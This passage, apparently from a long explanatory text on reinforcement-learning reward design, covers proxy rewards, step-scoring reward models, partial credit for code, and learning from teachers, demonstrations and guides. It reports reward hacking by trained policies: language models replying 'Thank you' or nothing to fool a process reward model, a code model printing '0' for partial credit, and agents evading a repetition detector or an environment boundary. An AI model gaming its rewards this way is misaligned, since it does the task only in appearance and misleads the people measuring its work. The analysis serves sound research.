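- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the system, such as speed on the highways but not on local streets.

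With five of the nine proxies, more capable policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because policies above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden drops came from rewarding average speed where a side road joins a highway. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the traffic slightly. With larger ones, it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Stopping can earn a higher reward than merging. If 19 cars drive at 20 metres per second while one stands still, the average is 19. If the last car merges and all 20 slow to 18, the average falls to 18, even though every car can now complete its trip.

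Other kinds of capability besides network size also hurt. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, the two rewards rose together early in training and then diverged, so the problem would not have shown up in an early check.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent the problem either. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, rollouts with a higher proxy reward also tended to have a higher true reward, even after training had gone wrong. A correlation describes only the rollouts that the current policy produces, and it may not hold for the new ones that training finds.

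Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Their verdict also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger policies reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. That counts as a failure if the patient wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who can afford the insulin is better off.

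### Scoring each step of a solution

In written mathematics, scoring each step of a solution plays the same role as placing targets along a track. A *process reward model* is a network trained to judge whether a step is correct or useful. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get its training data. People can label the steps by hand, as they did for the PRM800K dataset. Alternatively, a program can continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer, which is cheaper but often gives worse labels.

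Such a model can rank solutions that all end in a wrong answer, which is what is needed in a cold start. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

A second problem arises even if every score is accurate. Policy-gradient methods normally add up the rewards in a rollout, so the total depends on the number of steps. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being correct. If the reward for a step is that probability, a ten-step solution gets 9 points and a two-step solution gets 1.8, so adding unnecessary steps raises the total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability, which is never positive. The ten-step solution then gets −1.05 and the two-step solution gets −0.21, so the policy is rewarded for stopping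 early.

Adding also allows good steps to make up for a wrong one, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. In mathematics, a single wrong step can ruin the whole solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore replaced the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

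$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores.

A nine-step solution with a wrong answer shows the difference between summing the step rewards and using the minimum form. The first three steps only planned the work, but the process reward model scored them highly. With summing, these steps got advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six steps that carried out the solution all got negative ones. An update would therefore make the model plan more and solve less. With the minimum form, all nine advantages were negative, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

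To test this in training, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summing, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of training with a reward for correct final answers in about 30% as many steps.

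The minimum form still failed eventually. At about training step 270, the score from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, without information about whether more text will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Using the minimum removes the incentive to pad, since adding a step can never raise a minimum, but it keeps the incentive to leave steps out, since that can raise it.

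Adding a small amount of the true reward helped most. When Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a random tenth of the problems, training stayed stable. Combining these rewards with step scores gave the highest average score on all three models. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 53.3% with the combination, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for final answers alone. But nearly all of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three averages were within one percentage point. The evidence that rewarding correct final answers stabilizes training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

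### Partial credit for programs

The share of tests that a program passes gives a dense reward for code without a learned judge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this reward with one that is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They kept all other settings the same, sampled 16 programs per problem and trained for 768 steps. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

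The table gives the percentage of unseen problems solved, with one attempt and with the best of 16.

| Model and algorithm | 1 attempt, all-or-nothing | 1 attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
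| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these comparisons, partial credit clearly sped up early training, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. With 16 attempts, partial credit ended slightly behind in all four comparisons. Giving more weight to harder tests did not help, and neither did using partial credit for the first 256 steps and then switching.

The partial scores were dense. In groups where scores differed, 47% of programs scored between 0 and 1. To find out why this extra information didn't help, Li and colleagues took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which all 16 programs had failed. For each problem, they applied one small update based on partial credit and measured whether a known correct solution had become more likely. The solution's probability hardly changed, because the updates from different programs pulled in opposite directions.

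The number of passed tests was a poor guide to how close a program was to being right. On one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better approach scored lower because of a logical error. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into near misses and programs with the wrong approach. On 116 of the 318 problems that had both kinds, the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss.

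This probe tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it could miss a policy that improves by moving towards another. The full training runs also didn't begin from a complete cold start, because the models received the all-or-nothing reward often enough to learn from it. Partial credit could matter more when no program ever passes.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language with little training data. A correct program earned 1 point, and in one experiment a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed "0". The two models trained with this partial credit solved 13% and 16% of held-out problems, compared with 25% for a model rewarded only for correct programs.

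A program that prints "0" earns 0.2 points every time. If a serious attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c, it earns on average

$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - c)$$

This is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than c/4. A model whose programs crash 40% of the time must therefore solve more than 10% of the problems before trying earns more reward than not trying. The partial credit was supposed to help weak models, but it is most harmful to them.

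Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues dropped the partial credit and addressed the cold start by changing the prompt. For Fortran and OCaml, in which the model was very weak, they gave faulty programs to a stronger model and added its advice on common mistakes to the prompt. Rewards were still zero for the first several updates, but a success rate as low as 0.09%, or about one success every nine updates at 128 programs per update, was enough for learning to start.

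### Limiting the influence of the added reward

If a designer can't tell in advance whether a bonus will help, the learner can adjust its weight during training. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Hu, Wang and colleagues replaced the usual sum of task reward r and shaping reward f with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here z is a learned weight that can differ between situations. Training alternates between updating the policy on the combined reward and adjusting z. To adjust z, the program measures how much task reward the new policy earns, then changes z in the direction that would have increased that reward.

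Hu and colleagues tested their method on CartPole with a reward of −1 for dropping the pole and a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction of its lean. With left and right pushes as the only actions, plain PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps on average, and the shaped versions for nearly the maximum of 200. Adding the bonus without learned weights also worked well, so this experiment didn't show a need for them. Learned weights matter more when the bonus is harmful, and they report that their method can then ignore the bonus or even turn it into a useful one.

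However, the weights learn only from the task reward. If every rollout earns zero, the gradient for the weights is also zero and provides no information about whether the bonus helps the policy do the task. The method can correct a bad bonus only after the policy starts to get different task rewards.

Another approach is to let the extra guidance fade. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that an older method, which converts any advice into a changing potential, can change the best policy, contrary to its original proof. After they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, pushes the agent's choices towards the advice at the start and gradually reduces this push to zero. In their experiments, it sped up learning when the advice was good and still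 reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

Those experiments used the value-learning algorithm Sarsa. With a policy gradient, removing a bonus doesn't undo what the policy has learned from it. A boat that has learned to stay in the lagoon would never finish a race, so switching to a reward for finishing would cause a new cold start. Fading the bonus also has to happen at the right time. In Wu and colleagues' cabinet experiment, doubling the warm-up with the dense reward lowered the final score.

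Huang and Ontañón (2020) avoid this problem with *action guidance*, which they developed for a real-time strategy game. Helper agents learn from shaped rewards, while the main agent learns only from the sparse reward. The helpers choose most of the actions in the main agent's rollouts early in training, and their share then shrinks. This can lead the main agent to its first successes without rewarding it for collecting the helpers' bonuses. Huang and Ontañón report that the method kept most of the speed of shaping while still training the agent on the true objective. It requires helpers that sometimes succeed at the real task, because a helper that only circles in a lagoon would give the main agent nothing to learn from.

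### When the sparse test is wrong

Training only on the final outcome doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. In the first StarCraft II experiments that Dharna and colleagues describe, the agents had no shaping reward. Their rewards rose as hoped, but they had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then fought the battle. The researchers had to change how the environment handled its boundary.

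Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem can fail in a similar way. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined scores for reasoning steps with checked answers, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the check at training step 361. The policy learned to repeat itself, and training had collapsed by step 365. When the researchers gave such solutions no reward, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

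## Game levels and robot hands: learning with a trained teacher or demonstrations

A designer who distrusts extra rewards can keep the sparse reward and help the learner find it by using the behaviour of a person or another program that can already do the task, even badly. Much current work of this kind builds on three older methods. Kickstarting trains a student to match a teacher's action probabilities, demonstration-augmented policy gradient mixes recorded actions into the update, and jump-start reinforcement learning has a guide carry out the first part of each attempt.

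### Kickstarting

Research groups often have a trained agent and want to try a new network design, which normally means training again from zero. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the old agent as a teacher and added a term to the new agent's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\ell_{\text{kick}} = \ell_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k \, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S), \qquad H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s_t) \log \pi_S(a \mid s_t)$$

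Here ℓ_RL is the ordinary policy-gradient loss, π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student, and λ_k is the weight on the teacher at update k. H is the *cross-entropy*, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.69 for a student that gives each 0.5 and 0.33 for a student that matches the teacher. The cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence of the teacher from the student only by a constant, so both have the same gradient.

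The student generates all the rollouts, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the states the student reaches. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compared this with training on the teacher's rollouts. On average, students that trained on their own states needed about a third as many steps to match the teacher's performance. A student that sees only the teacher's rollouts doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes.

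In the 20-step corridor, the reward alone gives each parameter a gradient of about 5 in 10 million. With λ = 1 and a teacher that always picks the right action, the cross-entropy adds 0.5 for the first step, a million times more. It adds only about 0.001 for the tenth step, because one rollout in 512 gets that far. But as the student learns the early steps, more of its rollouts reach the later ones, and the teacher's signal for those steps grows stronger, even if the student never receives a reward.

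Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting on DMLab-30, 30 tasks in three-dimensional game levels, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. They scaled each task's score so that human performance was 100, capped scores at 100 and averaged them across tasks. They trained all agents with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method with a critic. The student was a large network with 15 convolutional layers. The table compares three ways of training it for 10 billion frames.

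| Training | Final score | Frames to reach a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51.9 | 8.14 billion |
| With one small teacher | 56.9 | 5.31 billion |
| With an expert teacher for each task | 73.8 | 0.85 billion |

The small teacher had only two convolutional layers and scored 39.7, so its student finished with a much higher score. When taught by the experts, the student reached a score of 50 in about a tenth as many frames as the network trained from scratch, and its final score was 42% higher than that network's.

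One laser-tag level was a clear case of a cold start. With a single opponent in a maze, there was so rarely anyone to tag that neither the agent trained from scratch nor the expert trained only on that level learned to play. With three opponents, rewards were more frequent, and the expert trained on that level learned well. The student trained on both levels and learned to play both. It used the three-opponent expert, while the weight on the failed one-opponent expert soon fell to zero.

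### When to withdraw the teacher

A student that keeps matching its teacher can't become much better than the teacher. With λ fixed at 1, Schmitt and colleagues' student did well early but finished at 41.2, barely above its small teacher and about 11 points below the same network trained from scratch. Reducing λ steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 2 billion frames gave a final score of 60.8, while reducing it over 4 billion frames gave 53.1. Two of the six schedules they tried ended slightly below training from scratch.

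To avoid searching for a schedule by hand, they used *population-based training*. Several copies of the student train in parallel, each with its own λ, learning rate and entropy bonus. From time to time, the program compares a copy with another chosen at random, and if the other is clearly better, the first adopts its network and settings. The program also changes the settings slightly at random, so values of λ that suit the current stage of training spread through the population. In the run with one small teacher, λ had fallen almost to zero after 2 billion frames. The final score of 56.9 was below that of the best hand-made schedules, but nobody had to know the right schedule beforehand.

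A student can also get worse when the teacher is withdrawn. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested kickstarting on ten Atari games with a student that used DQN, a value-learning method. The teacher had trained for 400 million frames. The student trained for 10 million, and the weight on imitating the teacher reached zero after 6 million. The student's performance then dropped, and it never overtook the teacher.

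Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause was an inconsistency in the student's value estimates. A DQN student derives its action probabilities from these estimates, so training it to imitate the teacher also changes the estimates and can make them inaccurate predictions of returns. A policy-gradient student's policy is separate from its critic's estimates, which may be why Schmitt and colleagues' students kept improving.

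Their remedy, QDagger, first trains the student on recorded data from the teacher and then continues much like kickstarting. The student beat the teacher in 75% of runs. When they kept the teacher's weight constant instead of reducing it, the student improved on the teacher at first and then levelled off. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) reports a similar plateau for language-model agents when the teacher's guidance is never removed.

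### Twenty-five demonstrations for a robot hand

Kickstarting needs a teacher that can respond in any state the student reaches, but often only recordings of someone doing the task are available. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used such recordings to train a simulated robot hand with 24 joints. The hand had to carry a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, unlatch and open a door, and turn a pen to a given orientation. The sparse reward was for completing each task.

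They collected 25 successful demonstrations per task. For the first three tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset controlled the hand. Turning a pen was too hard without a sense of touch, so those demonstrations came from a policy they had trained for a long time with a carefully shaped reward.

Training begins with *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that makes the demonstrated actions more likely in the demonstrated states. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. A small early error led to a position that none of the 25 demonstrations contained.

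The second stage is reinforcement learning, with an extra term that keeps the demonstrations in use:

$$g = \sum_{(s,a) \in \rho_\pi} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \rho_D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \lambda_0 \lambda_1^k \max_{\rho_\pi} A$$

The first sum is the ordinary policy gradient over the policy's own rollouts, ρ_π. The second runs over the demonstrations, ρ_D, and treats every demonstrated action as a good one. Its weight is the largest advantage in the current batch times λ₀λ₁ᵏ, where k is the number of updates so far. With the paper's values, λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, this factor starts at 0.1 and falls below 0.01 after 45 updates. By then, the policy may be as good as the demonstrations, and copying them would hold it back.

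The second term lets the policy learn different parts of a demonstration at different times. Once the hand can pick up the hammer reliably, the recordings of how to strike the nail become useful again. The term can't solve a complete cold start by itself, so the cloned policy has to provide some early success. If every rollout earned zero and the critic correctly predicted zero, the largest advantage would be zero, and so would the demonstration term.

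The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time the policy needed to reach a 90% success rate. All three columns use the *natural policy gradient*, the rescaled version described earlier.

| Task | Sparse reward with demonstrations | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Sparse reward, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never learned |
| Hammering | 6.1 | 50 | Never learned |
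| Opening the door | 4.7 | 16.2 | Never learned |
| Turning the pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Compared with the shaped reward, demonstrations cut training time by factors ranging from 3.5 for the door to 29 for the pen. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the gain on the ball task as almost 30-fold, but the hours they report give a factor of 17. The pen result is the largest gain but the least persuasive, because its 3.3 hours exclude the time spent training the policy that supplied the demonstrations. A person supplied the demonstrations for the door task, where the gain was smaller.

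Demonstrations also led to better behaviour. The policies trained on shaped rewards gripped the hammer awkwardly and moved the wrist oddly at the door. On the ball task, they coped poorly with objects of a different size or weight, whereas policies trained with demonstrations handled far more variation. Shaped rewards specify where the object should go, but it is hard to write down everything that makes a grip sensible. All the experiments were in simulation, where the policy received the exact positions of the objects.

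### Jump-starting: the guide goes first

Starting the learner as a copy of a working policy does not always help. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a method that relies on a critic. The policy began at a medium level, but the critic was untrained, and its feedback was so poor that the policy lost what it had learned.

Their alternative uses two policies in each rollout. A fixed *guide* takes the first h steps, and the learner takes the rest. At the start of training, h is large, so the learner has little left to do. Once the two together do well enough, h shrinks, until it reaches zero and the learner does the whole task alone. The guide can be anything that can choose actions, such as a trained policy, an imitation of demonstrations or a hand-written script.

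In the 20-step corridor, suppose that the guide knows the way and takes the first 19 steps. The learner has one choice to make and gets it right half the time. When it has learned this step, the guide stops after 18, and the learner again has only one unfamiliar choice. At each stage, the gradient for the new step is about

$$p(1 - p) = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.25$$

This is about half a million times larger than the gradient from scratch. The learner needs about two attempts on average to find each new correct action, or about 40 in total, plus more to make each choice reliable. Without help, it would need about a million attempts to reach the reward even once. The signal moves backwards from the goal, whereas in kickstarting it moved forwards from the start.

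The guide doesn't have to be good. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it completes the corridor in only 12% of attempts and reaches the last cell in 13.5%, which is often enough for the learner to practise the last step. The learner can become much more reliable than the guide.

### What the guide has to cover

Uchendu and colleagues proved that a guide can reduce training time from exponential to polynomial. In a corridor of H steps, which they call a combination lock, a learner that tries actions at random without a guide needs an average of 2^H attempts to reach the reward for the first time.

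The result with a guide depends on a *coverage assumption*:

$$\max_{s,\,h} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi^g}(s)} \le C$$

The numerator is the probability that the best policy is in state s at step h, and the denominator is the same probability for the guide. C is therefore small if the guide often reaches the states that the best policy goes through. C is about 7.4 for the guide that is right 90% of the time and 524,288 for a guide that chooses at random.

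If the assumption holds and the number of states is finite, the learner's expected return after T attempts falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$C\,H^{5/2}\,|S|^{1/2}\,|A|\,/\,T^{1/2}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as C²H⁵. This concerns growth and says little about short tasks. At 20 steps, H⁵ is 3.2 million, which is already more than 2²⁰. At 100 steps, H⁵ is 10 billion and 2^H is about 10³⁰.

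The assumption concerns only states, while Jia and colleagues' coverage coefficient concerns pairs of states and actions. Suppose the guide walks correctly to the last cell and then always makes the wrong choice. It never succeeds, and its recorded rollouts don't contain the correct last action, so a learner that only studied the recordings would have no evidence about that action. But the guide visits every necessary state, so C is 1, and a learner that takes over in the last cell can find the right action by trying both.

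The proof covers a simplified version of the method that learns one step at a time and keeps the later steps fixed. It also requires an efficient way to learn each single choice, which is much easier than exploring a long task.

### Robot results and a failed test on Atari

Uchendu and colleagues tried jump-starting on a simulated robot arm with camera input. One task was to lift any object from a set of bins, and the other was to lift a particular object. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The guide imitated a set of demonstrations, and the learner used QT-Opt, a value-learning method. The table compares the success rates of this method with those of QT-Opt without a guide but with the same demonstrations in its store of experience.

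| Task | Demonstrations | Imitation alone | QT-Opt without a guide | QT-Opt with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| Any object | 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| Particular object | 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| Particular object | 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |

On the easier task, 2,000 demonstrations were enough for QT-Opt to find the reward without a guide. With only 20, it had no success without the guide and a 91% success rate with it. Each result is an average of three runs.

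In another test, the guide lifted an object 90% of the time but picked the requested one only 5% of the time. It still helped the learner pick the requested object, nearly as much as a guide trained for that task did. This fits the theory, since the guide brought the gripper to the objects and the learner could then work out which one to take.

Choosing the guide's handover point at random in each rollout gave about the same final performance as moving it steadily earlier, although performance improved faster at first with the steady schedule. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting in useful states, whether or not they appear in order of difficulty.

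The results were more mixed when the learner was IQL, a method designed for learning from recorded data. In a medium-sized maze for a simulated four-legged robot, a guide raised the score from 32.8 to 86.7 with 100,000 steps of recorded data. With a million steps, IQL did equally well without it. When a robot hand had to open a door, the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 with the standard dataset.

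None of these learners used a policy gradient. In principle, the method works with any learner that explores, but these experiments don't show how much it would help PPO.

Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from jump-starting in their Atari experiments, and letting the guide act for long stretches made the results worse. They think the student never learned to correct its own early mistakes, because the guide kept taking it to states it might not reach alone. Their test also didn't involve a cold start. The student reached about 39% of the teacher's score without help, so a guide had less to fix.

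### A guide made of text

In language models, the beginning of a correct written solution, called a *prefix*, takes the place of a guide's first steps. The model starts from the prefix and writes the rest. Several recent methods combine this with GRPO or similar algorithms, applying jump-starting to policy gradients.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the success rate on a hard problem rises with the length of the prefix, from almost zero without one to almost 100% when the prefix is long enough. At some length in between, a group contains both right and wrong answers, which GRPO requires. The best length differs between problems and shrinks as the model improves, so a length chosen at the start of training soon makes the problem too easy.

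*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) starts with long prefixes and gradually shortens them, and also trains the model on the expert's text in the prefix. Training therefore moves from near-imitation to ordinary reinforcement learning. *MOER* (2026) also shortens its prefixes, and found that accuracy with a prefix and accuracy without one converged during training. This is weak evidence that the model had learned what the prefixes contained, since a shorter prefix gives less help anyway.

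A prefix can be useful even when it is wrong. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used smaller, weaker models to write the prefixes. The main model often recovered from a poor beginning, and it seemed to benefit from being put in situations it would not have created itself. Prefixes from closely related models helped less, probably because they resembled what the main model would have written. Reaching new states mattered more than choosing the right actions, as with the guide that always fails in the last cell.

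### A teacher that is wrong in places

Kickstarting is more vulnerable than jump-starting to a teacher's bad choices, because the student copies them. Suppose the teacher in the corridor is right everywhere except at step 10, where it always ends the attempt. A student that matches it closely will almost never get past step 10, so it will never find the reward that could correct the mistake. It would do better with no advice at that step. If the teacher gave the correct action a probability of even 5%, a student that matched it exactly would succeed in 5% of attempts, and training on the reward could then make that action more likely.

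Centa and Preux (2023), in *Soft Action Priors*, studied this problem on 1,000 randomly generated grid mazes. They started with competent teachers and replaced the advice in a few important states with deliberately bad advice. An agent typically visited about 130 different states during training, and bad advice in just three of them made standard methods learn more slowly than an agent with no teacher.

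Their solution is to learn a separate weight ω(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. In its simplest form, the student receives an extra reward of

$$\omega(s)\,\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$$

where π₀ is the teacher. If the teacher gives the chosen action a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1, and if it gives the action 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6. The student therefore pays for departing from the teacher's advice, but only as much as ω(s) allows. A more stable version adds a cross-entropy loss with the same weight, much as in kickstarting.

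The program adjusts the weights and the critic together. It compares the critic's predictions with the task's own rewards and changes ω(s) according to how well the teacher's bonus accounts for the difference. Where the teacher's advice doesn't fit what the student experiences, its weight tends to fall. All the weights started at about 0.5, and those of rarely visited states hardly moved. In the mazes with three bad states, the learned weights averaged 0.30 in those states and 0.43 in the others. The difference was fairly small, but it was enough for the student to learn faster than an agent without a teacher. When the teacher was good everywhere, learning the weights did not hurt the student's performance.

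PPO with the learned weights beat plain PPO on four of five simulated robots. PPO with a fixed weight made no progress on two of the five, even though each teacher was the best policy from the earlier training runs. But Centa and Preux had to choose how quickly the learned weights could change, and the best setting differed between robots.

Like Hu and colleagues' learned weights for shaping rewards, these weights can't correct for bad advice until the student has received some reward.

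### A loose hint for a robot arm

A more recent method reduces the risk by having the student follow the teacher only roughly. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with PPO. The teacher was a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. After extra training for the simulated tasks, the teacher succeeded about 40% of the time.

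Despite its name, the method is closer to kickstarting than to Uchendu and colleagues' jump-start, since the teacher never controls the arm. It supplies suggestions on at most 20% of the steps, and the extra loss is

$$1 - \cos(\text{angle between the student's movement and the teacher's})$$

If the teacher's suggested move is five centimetres left, a student that moves one centimetre left receives no penalty. The teacher provides the general direction, and the student learns from the reward how far to move. As the reward improves, the program queries the teacher less often, and once progress is steady it switches the teacher off for good.

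Moroncelli and colleagues simplified the rewards of standard simulated tasks to give less guidance. Over nine versions of these tasks, PPO alone succeeded 34% of the time within a fixed amount of training, and adding the directional hints raised this to 78%. When the student also had to match the size of the movements, the success rate was only 35%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the looser loss. On some tasks, the results varied widely between the six runs. In one pick-and-place task, exact matching did much better, at 87% against 39%.

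The student also did better than its teacher on a real arm. It lifted a cube 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the teacher, and completed a pick-and-place task 80% of the time, compared with 40%. On a third task, turning a peg upright, the student succeeded only 20% of the time.

Even teachers with a success rate of about 10% sped up learning in these experiments, so Moroncelli and colleagues concluded that the teacher's own performance is not critical. Their other set of experiments suggests that it can be critical. On tasks ten times longer than usual, with a teacher that never withdrew and a loss that required exact matching, the average success rate was 8% with the 10% teacher and 40% with the 40% teacher. PPO alone never succeeded within the same amount of training.

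### The price of a teacher

Speed-ups like these usually leave out the teacher's own training. Schmitt and colleagues' small teacher trained for 10 billion frames, and it let the large student reach a score of 50 with 2.8 billion fewer frames. If every frame took the same compute, the savings would exceed the teacher's training only with the fourth student. In practice this might happen sooner, because a small network takes less compute to run. The tenfold saving with expert teachers also leaves out the training of all the experts.

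Learning from a teacher saves more computation when the teacher already exists. In Agarwal and colleagues' Atari experiments, the teacher had taken a week to train on each game, but a student using QDagger could overtake it with a fortieth as many frames as the teacher had used. A group that tries many designs can reuse the same teacher for each one. For a robot arm, adapting a large model to the task and running it during training also take computing time, so fewer attempts don't always reduce the total.

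A teacher can also bring back the problem of reward design. In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), the student receives only a sparse reward for driving, but its teacher first trains on a dense one. Somebody still has to write that dense reward, and the teacher can pass its flaws on to the student. A teacher trained on the CoastRunners score, for example, would teach its student to circle in the lagoon.

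## Minecraft's diamond pickaxe: item rewards and a policy learned from people

A teacher is easier to train when people have already recorded themselves doing the task. The internet has a vast supply of such recordings for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a large, randomly generated world. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used these videos to train a policy that could make a diamond pickaxe. They also wrote a dense reward for the task, but it achieved almost nothing without what the policy had learned from the videos.

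Making a diamond pickaxe takes a long chain of steps. A player chops trees for logs, cuts the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe mines cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe mines iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and the ingots go into an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamonds for the final pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to finish the chain, while the policy had ten minutes.

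The policy also had to play as people do, receiving the screen image twenty times per second and choosing which keys to press and how to move the mouse. Earlier projects had simplified Minecraft with single commands for crafting or attacking, but this policy had to drag items around a menu with the cursor.

With these controls, a player already facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. A policy that attacks with probability one half at each step succeeds about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) attempts, the same odds as crossing three of the 20-step corridors in a row. A full training run had 16.8 billion steps. Even if every step had started a new attempt at a tree, the chance of collecting a single log would have been about 1 in 70 million.

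### A reward built backwards

Baker and colleagues started from the diamond pickaxe and worked backwards. They gave points for the pickaxe, then for the three diamonds and two sticks that go into it, then for the iron pickaxe that mines the diamonds, and so on down to logs. They then added some items that people find useful along the way, such as coal and torches. These are some of the entries:

| Item | Number rewarded | Points for each |
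|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Plank | 20 | 1/20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 |

Each kind of item has a base value of 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on how late in the chain it comes. For items that a player needs in bulk, each one earns the base value divided by the quantity needed. At a full point per plank, 20 planks would earn 20 times as much as the crafting table they lead to.

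The policy keeps the points for an item after using it up, as with gold in Dota 2. The quantity limits still prevent it from making planks endlessly for reward, since the 21st plank earns nothing.

Even with points for every item, the reward is sparse in places. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With the training discount factor of 0.999, a diamond 10,000 actions away is worth about 0.0001 points.

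The reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn points for cobblestone is to dig straight down, leaving the crafting table behind. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table, so a good player spends a few seconds picking up the table first.

### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

An online video shows what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed, so it can't be used directly for behaviour cloning. Baker and colleagues solved this in three steps:

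1. They paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse.
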